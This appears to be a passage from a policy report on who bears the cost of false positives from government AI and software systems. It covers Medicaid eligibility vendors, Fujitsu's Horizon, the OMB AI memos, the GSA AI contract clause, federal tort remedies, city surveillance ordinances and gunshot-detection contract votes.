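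Most of that money comes from federal taxpayers. The federal government generally pays 90% of the cost of developing a Medicaid eligibility system and 75% of the cost of operating it. A state therefore pays $100,000 for a $1 million change that counts as development. This makes repairs affordable for states but weakens their incentive to argue that the vendor should do the work for free.

Federal penalties do not make up for this. A state may have to repay federal money if too much of its Medicaid spending goes to people who do not qualify, but the calculation leaves out eligible people the state wrongly refused. New York's gunshot formula likewise penalizes missed cases but not false positives.

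Lawyers for Medicaid recipients have also gone to the Federal Trade Commission, an approach that worked against the weapon scanner company Evolv. In January 2024 the National Health Law Program, with the Electronic Privacy Information Center and another group, asked the agency to investigate Deloitte over errors in Texas's system.

States will soon need more changes from these vendors. A 2025 federal law requires most states to check, by January 2027, whether many adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. Adding this check is clearly a change to the software, so states will generally have to pay for it. If the software then misses a person's hours, the state and the vendor will have to decide whether the cause is a defect or a gap in the data the state supplied.

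### Fujitsu and the Post Office

In the United Kingdom, taxpayers have paid for a similar failure, while the contribution from the vendor, Fujitsu, remains unsettled. Horizon, the accounting software at the center of the Post Office scandal, did not use AI. From 1999, the Post Office used it in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster repay it. Many paid from their savings, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

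The evidence against Horizon came from a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters. In 2019 the Post Office agreed to pay them £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case. The same year, a High Court judge found that errors in the software could create false shortfalls. Fujitsu was not a defendant. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning most of the convictions, and by mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation.

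Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, told members of Parliament in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to the compensation. This acknowledgment did not commit Fujitsu to an amount or a deadline. The government and Fujitsu agreed in March 2025 to begin talks. As of January 2026, Fujitsu was waiting for the public inquiry to finish and had neither paid anything toward the compensation nor named a sum. The Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon.

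## US federal rules for buying AI

US federal agencies also buy systems that flag people, such as face recognition for immigration agents and fraud detection software for benefit programs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sets the rules for buying and using these systems. Agencies must test and monitor the riskiest ones and offer people a way to appeal, but no OMB rule settles who pays when a flag is wrong. That depends on the contract and on older laws that limit when anyone can claim money from the United States.

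### From the 2024 memos to the 2025 memos

The Biden administration issued two memos on AI in 2024. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and M-24-18 covered purchasing. On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced both. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) governs how they buy it.

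According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the new rules kept much of the earlier system, including the chief AI officers, whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024, and the public inventories of how agencies use AI.

The 2024 memo generally required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refused benefit. M-25-21 provides for appeals but doesn't require this notice, so people who don't know that software wrongly flagged them may not know what to challenge.

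### Which systems count as high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, matching faces, tracking vehicles over time, detecting weapons or violent activity, and detecting benefit fraud. Nearly all the kinds of AI described in earlier sections would be on the list if federal agencies used them.

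The memo covers executive branch agencies but not city police or state benefit offices. It excludes AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the high-impact rules. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. That definition would probably exclude a federal copy of MiDAS, the Michigan system that falsely accused people of unemployment fraud.

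An agency may decide that a listed use is not high-impact if an official gives the reasons in writing and the agency publishes a summary. The official would most likely say that the AI's output is only a lead. Human review alone does not exempt a system, but according to a footnote, AI can contribute to a listed kind of decision without being a principal basis for it. An agency with a lead-only policy could therefore argue that its face searches need none of the safeguards for high-impact AI, even if its officers usually arrest the person the software suggests.

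M-25-22 words the test as "the primary basis" rather than "a principal basis", although it cites M-25-21 for the definition. The difference could matter in a case like Porcha Woodruff's in Detroit, where the face match was arguably a principal basis for her arrest, but the primary basis was probably the victim's choice of her photograph.

### The minimum practices

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document seven practices for each high-impact use:

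| Practice | What the agency must do | How much room the wording leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Prepare tests that reflect expected real-world results | An agency without access to the model may send test data to the vendor and receive the results |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on civil rights | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
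| Monitoring | Test the system and have people review it periodically | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret and act on the output | No minimum amount |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and a fail-safe that limits serious harm | The fail-safe applies only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | "Where appropriate" |

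If a use of AI does not comply with the required practices, the agency must safely stop it, which is a stronger sanction than any service credit described earlier. But none of the practices sets a maximum error rate. A system whose alerts were right 8% of the time could comply if the agency had tested it, documented the result and decided to go ahead.

An official must sign the impact assessment to accept the risk for the agency, although the person wrongly flagged bears much of that risk. The assessment's cost analysis covers direct costs and expected savings. Officials must separately consider effects on privacy and civil rights, but they do not have to estimate how much money false positives would cost the people flagged.

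An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilot programs are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", but this is unlikely to help someone stopped on the street by a law enforcement officer.

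Outsiders cannot easily tell which agencies met the April 2026 deadline. Each agency had to keep records of its compliance and be ready to report to OMB. Agencies must publish their AI inventories and summaries of their waivers and exemptions, but they need not publish impact assessments or test results. An agency that lists no waivers may have complied fully or may have failed to notice that it needed one.

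### What the buying memo requires in contracts

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts only when an agency uses an option to extend them after that date. The memo excludes national security systems, purchases by intelligence agencies, common products with some AI built in, such as word processors, and AI that a contractor chooses to use in its own work.

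The strongest requirements concern testing. A contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency must test on data that it chooses, that the vendor cannot see, and that resembles real data as closely as possible. For face recognition, that would mean poor security camera stills rather than clean mugshots. The vendor may run the tests itself only if the agency monitors them closely and gets detailed results. SoundThinking's 97% accuracy figure, based on errors that police reported, would not meet this standard.

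The contract must also describe how the vendor tests its product, and it cannot prevent the agency from sharing the results internally. The memo does not require the agency to share them with the public or with a defendant the system has flagged.

Before choosing a vendor, agencies must test the competing products "to the greatest extent practicable". Many cities have had to sign contracts before they could try a product. The memo does not mention the US standards agency NIST or its face recognition tests, but OMB promised a separate guide to buying biometric AI.

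The contract terms that could make a vendor pay for errors are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to correct behavior that the contract defines as unacceptable, which could include exceeding a certain share of false alerts. It also encourages them to require a return to an earlier version if an update performs worse, and to tie part of the payment to good performance. OMB tells agencies that tie payment to performance to check that the measure matches their actual goal. New York's gunshot-detection formula would fail that check because it does not penalize false alarms.

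Neither memo has a rule on indemnities, liability caps or compensation for people wrongly flagged.

### Why the memos do not bind vendors

OMB addresses its memos to the heads of agencies. According to a footnote in M-25-21, the memo gives the public no rights and places no duties on anyone outside the agencies. If an agency signs a contract that gives it no right to test the system, the agency has violated OMB's policy, but the vendor has not breached the contract. To bind the vendor, the agency has to negotiate that right into the contract or insert a standard clause from the federal acquisition regulations.

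Some standard federal clauses already affect who pays. The usual terms for commercial products have long included a warranty that the product is merchantable and fit for the purpose described in the contract. Sacramento's contract with SoundThinking disclaims both promises. The federal terms also generally exclude consequential damages for defects in a product the agency has accepted. An agency might therefore get a repair or refund for faulty face recognition software, but the vendor would probably argue that a payment to a wrongly arrested person was a consequential loss.

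Federal agencies are also better protected than cities against reverse indemnities. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not provided, so an agency's open-ended promise to cover a vendor's legal costs is generally unenforceable.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, including the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS). In March 2026 it proposed a standard AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the draft followed a public break between the government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over whether the government could use the models for all lawful purposes.

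GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" of any kind, so it could have covered face recognition and fraud scoring. It would have let agencies use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned that these included licensing terms the government had already accepted.

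These provisions could have increased false positives and made it harder for vendors to excuse them. Suppose a face recognition company barred customers from scanning crowds because its software made too many mistakes there. Under the March draft, an agency could have scanned crowds anyway wherever the law allowed it, and the company could no longer have blamed the agency for breaking its terms of use. But the draft did not make vendors liable for wrong matches, so an ordinary cap on damages would not have conflicted with the clause and would probably have survived.

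GSA revised the clause in June and issued a final text at the end of September:

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI capabilities | Large language models that process government data, with exceptions | Products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Duty on accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to make the system truthful and neutral | Develop and monitor the model under "unbiased AI principles" | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
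| When the government can suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| What the vendor may owe for shutting the system down | Reasonable costs, if it violated the "unbiased AI" terms | Capped, and only if it failed to fix a violation after written notice | Up to 25% of the affected order after termination for cause |

The phrase "unbiased AI principles" comes from a July 2025 executive order against what the president called "woke AI". OMB issued a further memo in December 2025 to carry out the order. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the memo requires AI contractors to provide documentation and disclosures, and directs agencies to revise their buying policies. The memo covers the political slant and truthfulness of language models, not the error rates of systems that match faces or sounds.

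#### Objections and changes

Vendors objected most to being held responsible for technology that other companies had built. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors cannot answer for models they do not control. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026) welcomed the narrower license in the June draft but called the duties for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, unworkable. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

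Their argument has some merit. A small company that builds a benefits chatbot on another company's model cannot retrain that model to fix its mistakes. But the agency usually has even less access to the model's developer, and if the company that sold the chatbot isn't responsible, the agency may have nobody to hold to account.

GSA's compromise keeps the main contractor responsible for carrying out the clause but requires only "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and it passes the duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA also relaxed its rules on foreign control for fully open models.

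Critics outside the industry were cautiously positive. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final terms a significant improvement but said an agency could still use the accuracy duty to put political pressure on a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected to the government's right to test them for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause does not define.

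#### What the final clause means for false positives

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, which lets GSA use it before completing a formal rule. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA must still hold another round of public comment before making the clause a permanent regulation.

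The clause is limited to language models, so it leaves out most of the systems that produce the false positives described so far, such as gunshot classifiers, plate readers and face matchers. It could cover a chatbot that reads benefit files and recommends which claimants to investigate.

If that chatbot wrongly accused people, the clause would give the agency limited help. The vendor would have seven days to report a material change that significantly worsened the system's performance. The agency could run its own tests and stop using the system. But a promise of "reasonable efforts" doesn't guarantee results, so a careful vendor could comply even if many of the accusations were wrong. If the agency ended a $2 million order for cause, the vendor would owe at most $500,000 toward the cost of shutting the system down, and none of that money would go to the people accused.

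#### The False Claims Act

The clause could expose vendors to larger penalties through the False Claims Act. Under this law, a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery.

Suppose an update doubles the number of honest claimants the chatbot flags. The vendor knows this, does not report it as the clause requires, and keeps sending invoices. If the agency paid $1 million for a service worth $600,000, the loss is $400,000 and the vendor could owe $1.2 million before penalties.

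In a False Claims Act case, the government or the whistleblower would have to prove both that the vendor broke its promise and that the misrepresentation was material to the government's decision to pay, as the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If the agency learned of the errors and kept paying, the vendor could argue that the errors were not material. Because "reasonable efforts" is a vague standard, it would also be harder to prove that the vendor knew it was in violation.

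The act covers all federal contractors, whether or not their contracts include the GSA clause. A face recognition company that falsified the tests required under M-25-22 could therefore be liable. This gives federal agencies a strong remedy when a company lies about its software's accuracy, but not when the company was honest and the software makes mistakes.

### What a wrongly flagged person can claim

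Section 1983, the law that Robert Williams and others used to sue city police, applies to people acting under state authority and does not normally cover federal agents. The Supreme Court once allowed some constitutional claims for damages against individual federal officers, but it has nearly ended them. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it refused to allow such claims against a Border Patrol agent.

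The main alternative is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for the wrongful acts of its employees. The government is liable if a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the act happened. The person must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and can sue once the agency rejects it or six months pass without a decision. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

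Several exceptions matter for false positives:

- **Policy choices.** The government is not liable for decisions that involve judgment based on public policy. Choosing a vendor or a match threshold would probably qualify.
- **Intentional wrongs.** The act generally bars claims for false arrest, false imprisonment and malicious prosecution, but Congress allowed them against federal law enforcement officers in 1974, after drug agents raided the wrong homes in Collinsville, Illinois.
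- **Misrepresentation.** The act bars claims based on false information. The government might use this exception if an analyst who is not a law enforcement officer sent agents the wrong name.
- **Contractors.** The government is not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. If the vendor's own reviewer picked the wrong face, the person would have to sue the vendor, which could try the government contractor defense from *Boyle*.

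*Martin v. United States* (2025) concerned FBI agents who broke into the wrong house in suburban Atlanta after the agent in charge relied on a personal GPS device. The Supreme Court held that the special rule for law enforcement officers does not override the exception for policy choices. It let the lawsuit by the family who lived there continue and told the lower court to reconsider whether that exception applied.

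OMB's memos could help claimants, even though they give people no right to sue. The policy exception does not protect an employee who ignores a specific, mandatory federal instruction, and an agency that deploys high-impact AI without the required impact assessment has arguably ignored one. The claimant would still have to show that the missing assessment led to the injury and that state law recognizes the claim. Phrases in the memos such as "when practicable" would help the government argue that its officials had a choice.

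People who lose federal benefits can appeal and recover them, but they usually can't get compensation for the harm caused by going without them. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let people whose disability payments had been wrongly stopped sue the responsible officials for harm such as emotional distress.

The Privacy Act lets citizens and lawful permanent residents claim damages when an inaccurate federal record leads to an adverse decision, but only if they show a financial loss and the agency acted intentionally or willfully. Agencies can exempt many law enforcement records. A separate law pays up to $50,000 for each year in prison to some people whose federal convictions a court has overturned, but it does not cover people who were arrested and released without a conviction.

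Most payments under the Federal Tort Claims Act come from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that the Treasury manages, rather than from the agency's budget. An agency's false positives can therefore cost federal taxpayers millions without reducing the agency's money for more software.

### The rules applied to a face recognition app

In June 2025, 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using an app called Mobile Fortify. Agents point a phone at a person's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, later said ICE officials had told the committee that agents could treat a match as definitive, even if the person had a birth certificate showing US citizenship.

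If Thompson's account is right, the app is high-impact under M-25-21, because its output is a principal basis for deciding whether to detain someone. The Department of Homeland Security also classified the app as high-impact in its public AI inventory, released in January 2026, which listed it as already in use and named the Japanese company NEC as the vendor. According to ICE's entry, the impact assessment was not finished, although agents had been using the app since the previous spring.

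The memo requires an assessment before deployment, but it gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place. ICE could argue that it had broken no rule before that date. Afterward, it needed a completed assessment or a waiver to keep using the app.

404 Media reported in January 2026 that, according to a border official's testimony, the app had given two different, incorrect names for the same woman in Oregon. A fail-safe could have warned agents to distrust the result when the two names disagreed, but that check would not catch an error that returned only one plausible name.

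Suppose the app matches a US citizen to a person with a deportation order, and agents hold him for three days. He could sue for false imprisonment under the Federal Tort Claims Act, because the agents are law enforcement officers. The government might answer that the agents reasonably believed the match, or that relying on the app was a policy choice. His case would be stronger if the agents had ignored his passport, and stronger still if a mandatory rule had required them to check it. If he won, the Judgment Fund would pay.

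NEC would owe him nothing unless he sued it separately and proved his case under state law. Whether NEC owed the department anything would depend on their contract. The app was in use before September 30, 2025, so the testing terms in M-25-22 would apply only if the department bought it again or extended the contract after that date. The GSA clause would not apply to the app, because it matches faces rather than generating text.

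## City surveillance ordinances and council votes on contracts

The federal rules don't cover city police, so the main outside check on them is usually the city council, which votes on large contracts. In some cities, an ordinance also requires the council to approve surveillance technology. A council vote can stop a purchase, and an ordinance can force a city to publish its contracts, but these measures rarely change who pays when an alert is wrong.

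### How a surveillance ordinance works

Oakland, California, adopted its ordinance in 2018, and San Diego followed in 2022. The current rules appear in Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) and San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024). Both cities follow roughly the same steps:

1. **Impact report.** Staff publish a report on how the technology works, what it costs, what alternatives they considered and how it could affect civil rights.
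2. **Public notice.** A privacy advisory board discusses the proposal at a public meeting. San Diego staff must first hold a community meeting in every council district where they plan to use the technology. If the board does not act within 90 days, staff can go to the council without its advice.
3. **Council vote.** The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the plan protects civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
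4. **Use policy.** The council adopts a legally enforceable policy on who may use the system, for what purposes, and how long the city keeps the data.
5. **Annual report.** Staff report each year on use, complaints, audits and costs. The council can then keep, change or withdraw its approval.
6. **Enforcement.** People affected by a violation can sue the city.

A council could treat false alarms as a cost in step 3, but neither ordinance requires anyone to count them. The impact report must include the manufacturer's product descriptions and summarize other governments' experience with the product, including figures on its effectiveness "if available" and any known failures. A council could therefore approve a gunshot detector after seeing only the vendor's accuracy figure.

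Oakland's annual surveillance reports must include crime statistics and other information that helps residents judge whether a system is effective, but crime statistics do not show how many alerts were wrong. Oakland also requires staff to identify the race of each person subject to the technology, unless the privacy commission finds that collecting the data would be too burdensome or invasive. This data could show the race of the people police scanned, but not which of them the system wrongly flagged.

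The volume of reports also limits how closely anyone can read them. One item in Oakland's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2022) covered annual reports on nine police technologies, including ShotSpotter, license plate readers and drones.

Oakland has gone further and banned face recognition. City staff may not use the technology, and they may not request or use a match from someone else. That would cover a case like the one in Fargo, where the lead came from a neighboring city's police. If staff receive a match they didn't request, they must report receiving it. They must also destroy it, unless the law requires them to keep it as evidence that helps a suspect. A ban prevents wrongful arrests based on the software, but police also lose its correct matches.

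San Diego's surveillance ordinance exempts the systems that the City Treasurer uses to collect money, so a program that wrongly flagged residents as owing the city a debt would not need review under it. It also exempts city employees assigned to federal task forces while they do that work. City ordinances do not govern state agencies, such as the one that ran Michigan's unemployment fraud system.

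### Contract terms and the right to sue

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires disclosure but no council vote. The police must publish a draft policy for each technology 90 days before using it, invite comments and then publish a final version. The three laws differ most in what a resident can do about a violation:

| | Oakland | San Diego, since 2024 | New York POST Act |
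|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require an error rate? | No | No | No |
| Does it limit contract terms? | Terms that conflict with the ordinance are void, and the city must publish its contracts | The same | No |
| Does it put duties on the vendor? | Almost none | Almost none | No |
| Who can sue the city? | Anyone can seek a court order; people affected can claim damages | Only people affected by a material violation, for damages | The act creates no right to sue |
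| Minimum damages | $1,000, or $100 a day if that is more | The same | None |
| Legal fees for a successful plaintiff | The court must award reasonable fees | The court may award up to $15,000 | None |

Vendors have almost no duties under the ordinances, which regulate the city. One exception is that anyone acting on the city's behalf, which could include a contractor, may not retaliate against city employees who report violations.

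The rule on conflicting terms can still affect vendors. Sacramento's contract with SoundThinking prevents the city from sharing alert data with most outsiders. If Oakland's use policy required the police to give such data to university researchers, a later contract clause forbidding this would be void. Even small cities have adopted rules of this kind. The *Surveillance Technology and Community Safety Ordinance* of Sebastopol, California, has a section on preventing secret contracts.

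Neither Oakland's nor San Diego's ordinance has a rule on who pays for errors, so a liability cap or disclaimer in a vendor's contract would normally still apply. Publishing the contract lets residents see that the vendor owes almost nothing for a wrong alert, but does not change that amount.

#### What a wrongly flagged person could claim

A lawsuit under a surveillance ordinance depends on whether the city broke a rule. Suppose a license plate reader misreads a character, and Oakland police hold a family at gunpoint. If the use policy requires officers to check the plate by eye before a stop, and they did not, the family could sue the city for violating the policy. They would not have to show that the officers violated the Constitution, as they would under Section 1983, the civil rights statute. If the policy doesn't require that check, or the officers followed the policy and still made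 a mistake, the ordinance gives the family no claim.

The minimum payment depends on how long a violation lasts, not how much harm it does. If the city kept someone's plate records for 60 days longer than its policy allowed, the minimum would be $6,000. For the family held for an hour, it would be $1,000, although they could claim more if they proved greater losses. The city pays in either case, and whether it can recover anything from the vendor depends on the indemnity in their contract.

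San Diego makes such a suit harder to bring. A person must first send the city a written claim and give it 30 days to fix the violation. If the city fixes it, that is a defense in court. The city can delete records that it should not have kept, but it is hard to see how it could fix a stop at gunpoint. The $15,000 limit on legal fees pays for 30 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour, far less than most contested lawsuits need.

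### Amendments and compliance

San Diego has loosened its ordinance twice. The original version gave the city one year to bring technology it already owned through the review. In 2023 the council extended this to four years, until September 2026.

The 2024 amendments, which the mayor proposed, removed the right of any person to ask a court to enforce the ordinance, and added the 30-day period and the cap on legal fees. They also deleted a rule that applied the ordinance whenever the city amended a surveillance contract or used an option to extend it. Once the council has approved a use policy, staff can sign new contracts for the same technology without another review under the ordinance, unless the contract expands what the technology can do.

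The mayor said the amendments would fix "unintended administrative consequences", and there is a fair case for them, since a full public review of every small contract change would take time that the board and the council could spend on new systems. But a city has the most leverage over a vendor when a contract is up for renewal. Under the amended rules, staff could renew a contract with a lower accuracy target or a smaller liability cap, and the ordinance would not require public notice first. Ordinary purchasing rules might still send a large contract to the council.

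Oakland's 2021 amendments mostly strengthened its ordinance. They extended the ban on face recognition to other biometric surveillance and to software that predicts crime. But staff no longer need approval to accept grants for technology that already has an approved policy. The council must still approve written agreements with outside companies to acquire surveillance technology, a rule that San Diego deleted.

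Seattle's current ordinance dates from 2017, when the Seattle City Council passed *CB 118930*. City staff screen proposed purchases to decide which count as surveillance. If they find that a department bought something without this screening, the chief technology officer informs the council, according to the City of Seattle's *Q2 2026 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026).

The Seattle process also includes a community working group, but its advice is not binding. In South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), the security researcher Cynthia Spiess said that the technology officer's letter to the council had included none of the group's recommendations. The officer said that police policy or the impact reports already dealt with them. Without the original recommendations, a council member could not easily check this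 claim.

New York's law relies on the city's inspector general for the police to audit compliance. A 2022 review by that office found that the police had covered several technologies with one policy, which made it hard to tell how they used each one. In 2025, the council passed bills to tighten the law. A city that published the required policy could comply fully with a law of this type even if most of its system's alerts were wrong.

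Detroit residents have enforced their city's 2021 ordinance in court. In 2024 the Michigan Court of Appeals held that the city had violated the ordinance by approving ShotSpotter contracts without publishing the required report in time. The service continued, and the council voted to renew it in 2026.

#### Withdrawing approval in San Diego

An ordinance has its strongest effect through the annual review. In October 2026 a San Diego council committee voted to end the use of Flock's license plate readers, a decision that still needed the full council's approval and that the mayor could veto (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). In November the full council withdrew its authorization for Flock and voted 5–2 to withdraw authorization for the city's Smart Streetlights (KPBS, 2026, *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*).

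The headline indicates that the cameras stayed up after the vote. Permission to use a system is separate from the contract to supply it, so a city that withdraws permission still has to end the contract under its terms and may owe fees until then. The vote also does not help a driver whom police had already stopped because of a false alert.

### The power to refuse a contract

A council can reject a contract or demand better terms even without a surveillance ordinance. Several cities used this power on gunshot detection contracts in 2026.

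On June 30, Detroit's city council voted 5–4 to keep ShotSpotter until March 2027 for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Council President James Tate, who had supported the system before, voted no because of the price. Tate said the company had refused to renegotiate "because we've been giving you a deal in the first place". Another member who voted no had seen no data showing the system was worth its cost. An assistant police chief described a shooting that nobody had reported to 911, in which an alert led officers to the victim, who was still alive.

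One more no vote would have defeated the renewal. The company could refuse to bargain because five members were willing to accept its terms.

**Springfield, Illinois.** The council withdrew its ShotSpotter renewal in September while the mayor sought changes. In *City Council to weigh ShotSpotter renewal*, Gardner Lara (2026) reported that an alderman, Shawn Gregory, planned an amendment, and that the renewal returned to the council's agenda on October 20 with its price unchanged at $1.1 million for three years.

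The city had more success with its license plate readers. In July, city leaders amended a two-year Flock renewal to add oversight requirements (WAND-TV, *Springfield approves new oversight rules for Flock camera system*). Vendors may accept rules on how a city uses a system more readily than a lower price or more liability, because such rules cost them little.

Phoenix's December renewal, which passed 8–1, allows up to $6.1 million over five years for a rival system, FireFLY, made by Crime Gun Intelligence Technologies. Buchanan reports that the police already own the 291 sensors and are paying for a subscription to keep using them, at about $4,200 per sensor a year. A city that owns hardware tied to one company's subscription has less room to bargain, because it may not be able to use the hardware if it cancels.

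The police told Buchanan that the system had cut response times in the areas it covers from 18 minutes to 12. That helps when someone has been shot, but officers would also respond faster to false alarms such as firecrackers. Most reviews of gunshot detection have studied ShotSpotter, so the Phoenix council had little independent evidence about false alarms from its own system.

#### Chicago's search for a replacement

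Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson ended the city's ShotSpotter contract, as he had promised in his campaign, and the city switched the system off in 2024. He has since faced pressure to buy a new one. Nine companies offered to replace ShotSpotter, but by June 2026, 13 months after officials disclosed the bids, the city had not chosen one, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026). Under city rules, the procurement department had until February 2027 to decide.

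Johnson argued that violence had fallen and police had responded faster since the city removed the system. But the University of Chicago study he cited for the response times did not include responses to gunfire. Its author, Robert Vargas, told the council that "a single before and after comparison cannot carry that weight". Vargas also said that the slower responses and extra deaths some people had predicted had not occurred.

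In November, Chicago voters answered an advisory question on whether the city should restart "gunshot detection technology that informs first responders when gunshots are detected". They overwhelmingly said yes, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The question did not mention the price or the possibility that police would respond to sounds that were not gunshots.

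Johnson's office announced a pilot in six police districts. In *Gunshot detection tech's future on Chicago ballots as Johnson pushes pilot*, Reed (2026) reported that Marty Quinn, the alderman behind the ballot question, called the pilot a delaying tactic. If officers recorded what they found after every alert, a pilot could give the city its own error figures before it signs a long contract. In *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, Lum (2026) reported that on November 18 the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay.

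The deadline shows that the council can refuse a contract much more easily than it can make the mayor's administration sign one. Still, Chicago may be in the best position of these cities to bargain over false alarms, since it has several bidders and no existing service to lose.

### New York's refusal to register a renewal

A New York City contract normally cannot take effect until the comptroller registers it. In February 2025, Comptroller Brad Lander declined to register the police department's ShotSpotter renewal, eight months after his office criticized the contract's accuracy formula in an audit.

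The New York City Comptroller refused to register the renewal because of procedural problems, not the audit, explaining that the power to register contracts covers only whether an agency followed the required procedure. One problem was the optional fourth year, priced at $85,097 per square mile, or about $7.7 million for the area covered. The police had also signed the renewal without the required legal approval for the changed terms.

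The police could fix both problems by dropping the extra year and obtaining the approvals, without changing the accuracy formula. In 2025, SoundThinking announced a three-year renewal, the length the original contract allowed. Lander could only urge Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch to insist on better results when she reconsidered the contract.

As the city's auditor, the comptroller's office could therefore measure unconfirmed alerts, but it could not reject a contract because of them. The POST Act did not give the council a vote on the renewal either. The police department still had the power to negotiate a penalty for false alarms. It pays for the service from its budget and loses officers' time to wrong alerts, but it does not bear the harm to the people its officers stop.

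## Model clauses and what signed contracts contain

Since 2023, several organizations have published recommended terms for government AI contracts, which a city can adapt if it wants to penalize vendors for false positives. These terms require much more testing and auditing than most signed contracts do. But the drafts described below leave the buyer to set the limit on false positives and the penalty for exceeding it.

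### Recommended terms

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide*, part of an AI framework that the US think tank published in 2026, makes the firmest recommendations on who pays. The council wants every contract to require the vendor to accept liability for system errors and indemnify the agency for civil rights violations that the system causes. The vendor would also have to report changes to the system and validate it again after updates, and the agency could refuse an update that alters the risk. SoundThinking's contract with Sacramento, by contrast, lets the company change its service at its own discretion.

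"System errors" would include false positives, although the guide does not use the term "false positives" and sets no limit on errors. The contract has to specify accuracy requirements, but the council suggests that vendors propose the metrics for judging success. A gunshot detection company could propose a formula like New York's, which counts false alarms as successes.

The indemnity would cover little in some serious cases. In Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit over her arrest in Detroit, the court found no civil rights violation, so the city could have claimed little under such a clause, except perhaps its legal fees. The guide also does not mention liability caps. Even if North Port had obtained both promises from Clearview, it could have recovered no more than $11,400 in the first year with Clearview's cap in place.

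The GovAI Coalition is a network of public employees that grew out of San José's efforts in 2023 to get companies to explain their products, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition* page. In March 2024 it reported having over 400 members from more than 150 agencies (GovAI Coalition 2024). By June 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from 900 agencies, according to Kim and Kesari, and it does not let vendors sit on its procurement committee.

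Its two most relevant templates are the AI FactSheet and the Vendor Agreement. In the FactSheet, the vendor describes its training data, test conditions and performance figures. The Vendor Agreement is a legal addendum that requires the vendor to plan for and fix AI incidents, and to let the agency monitor and audit the system.

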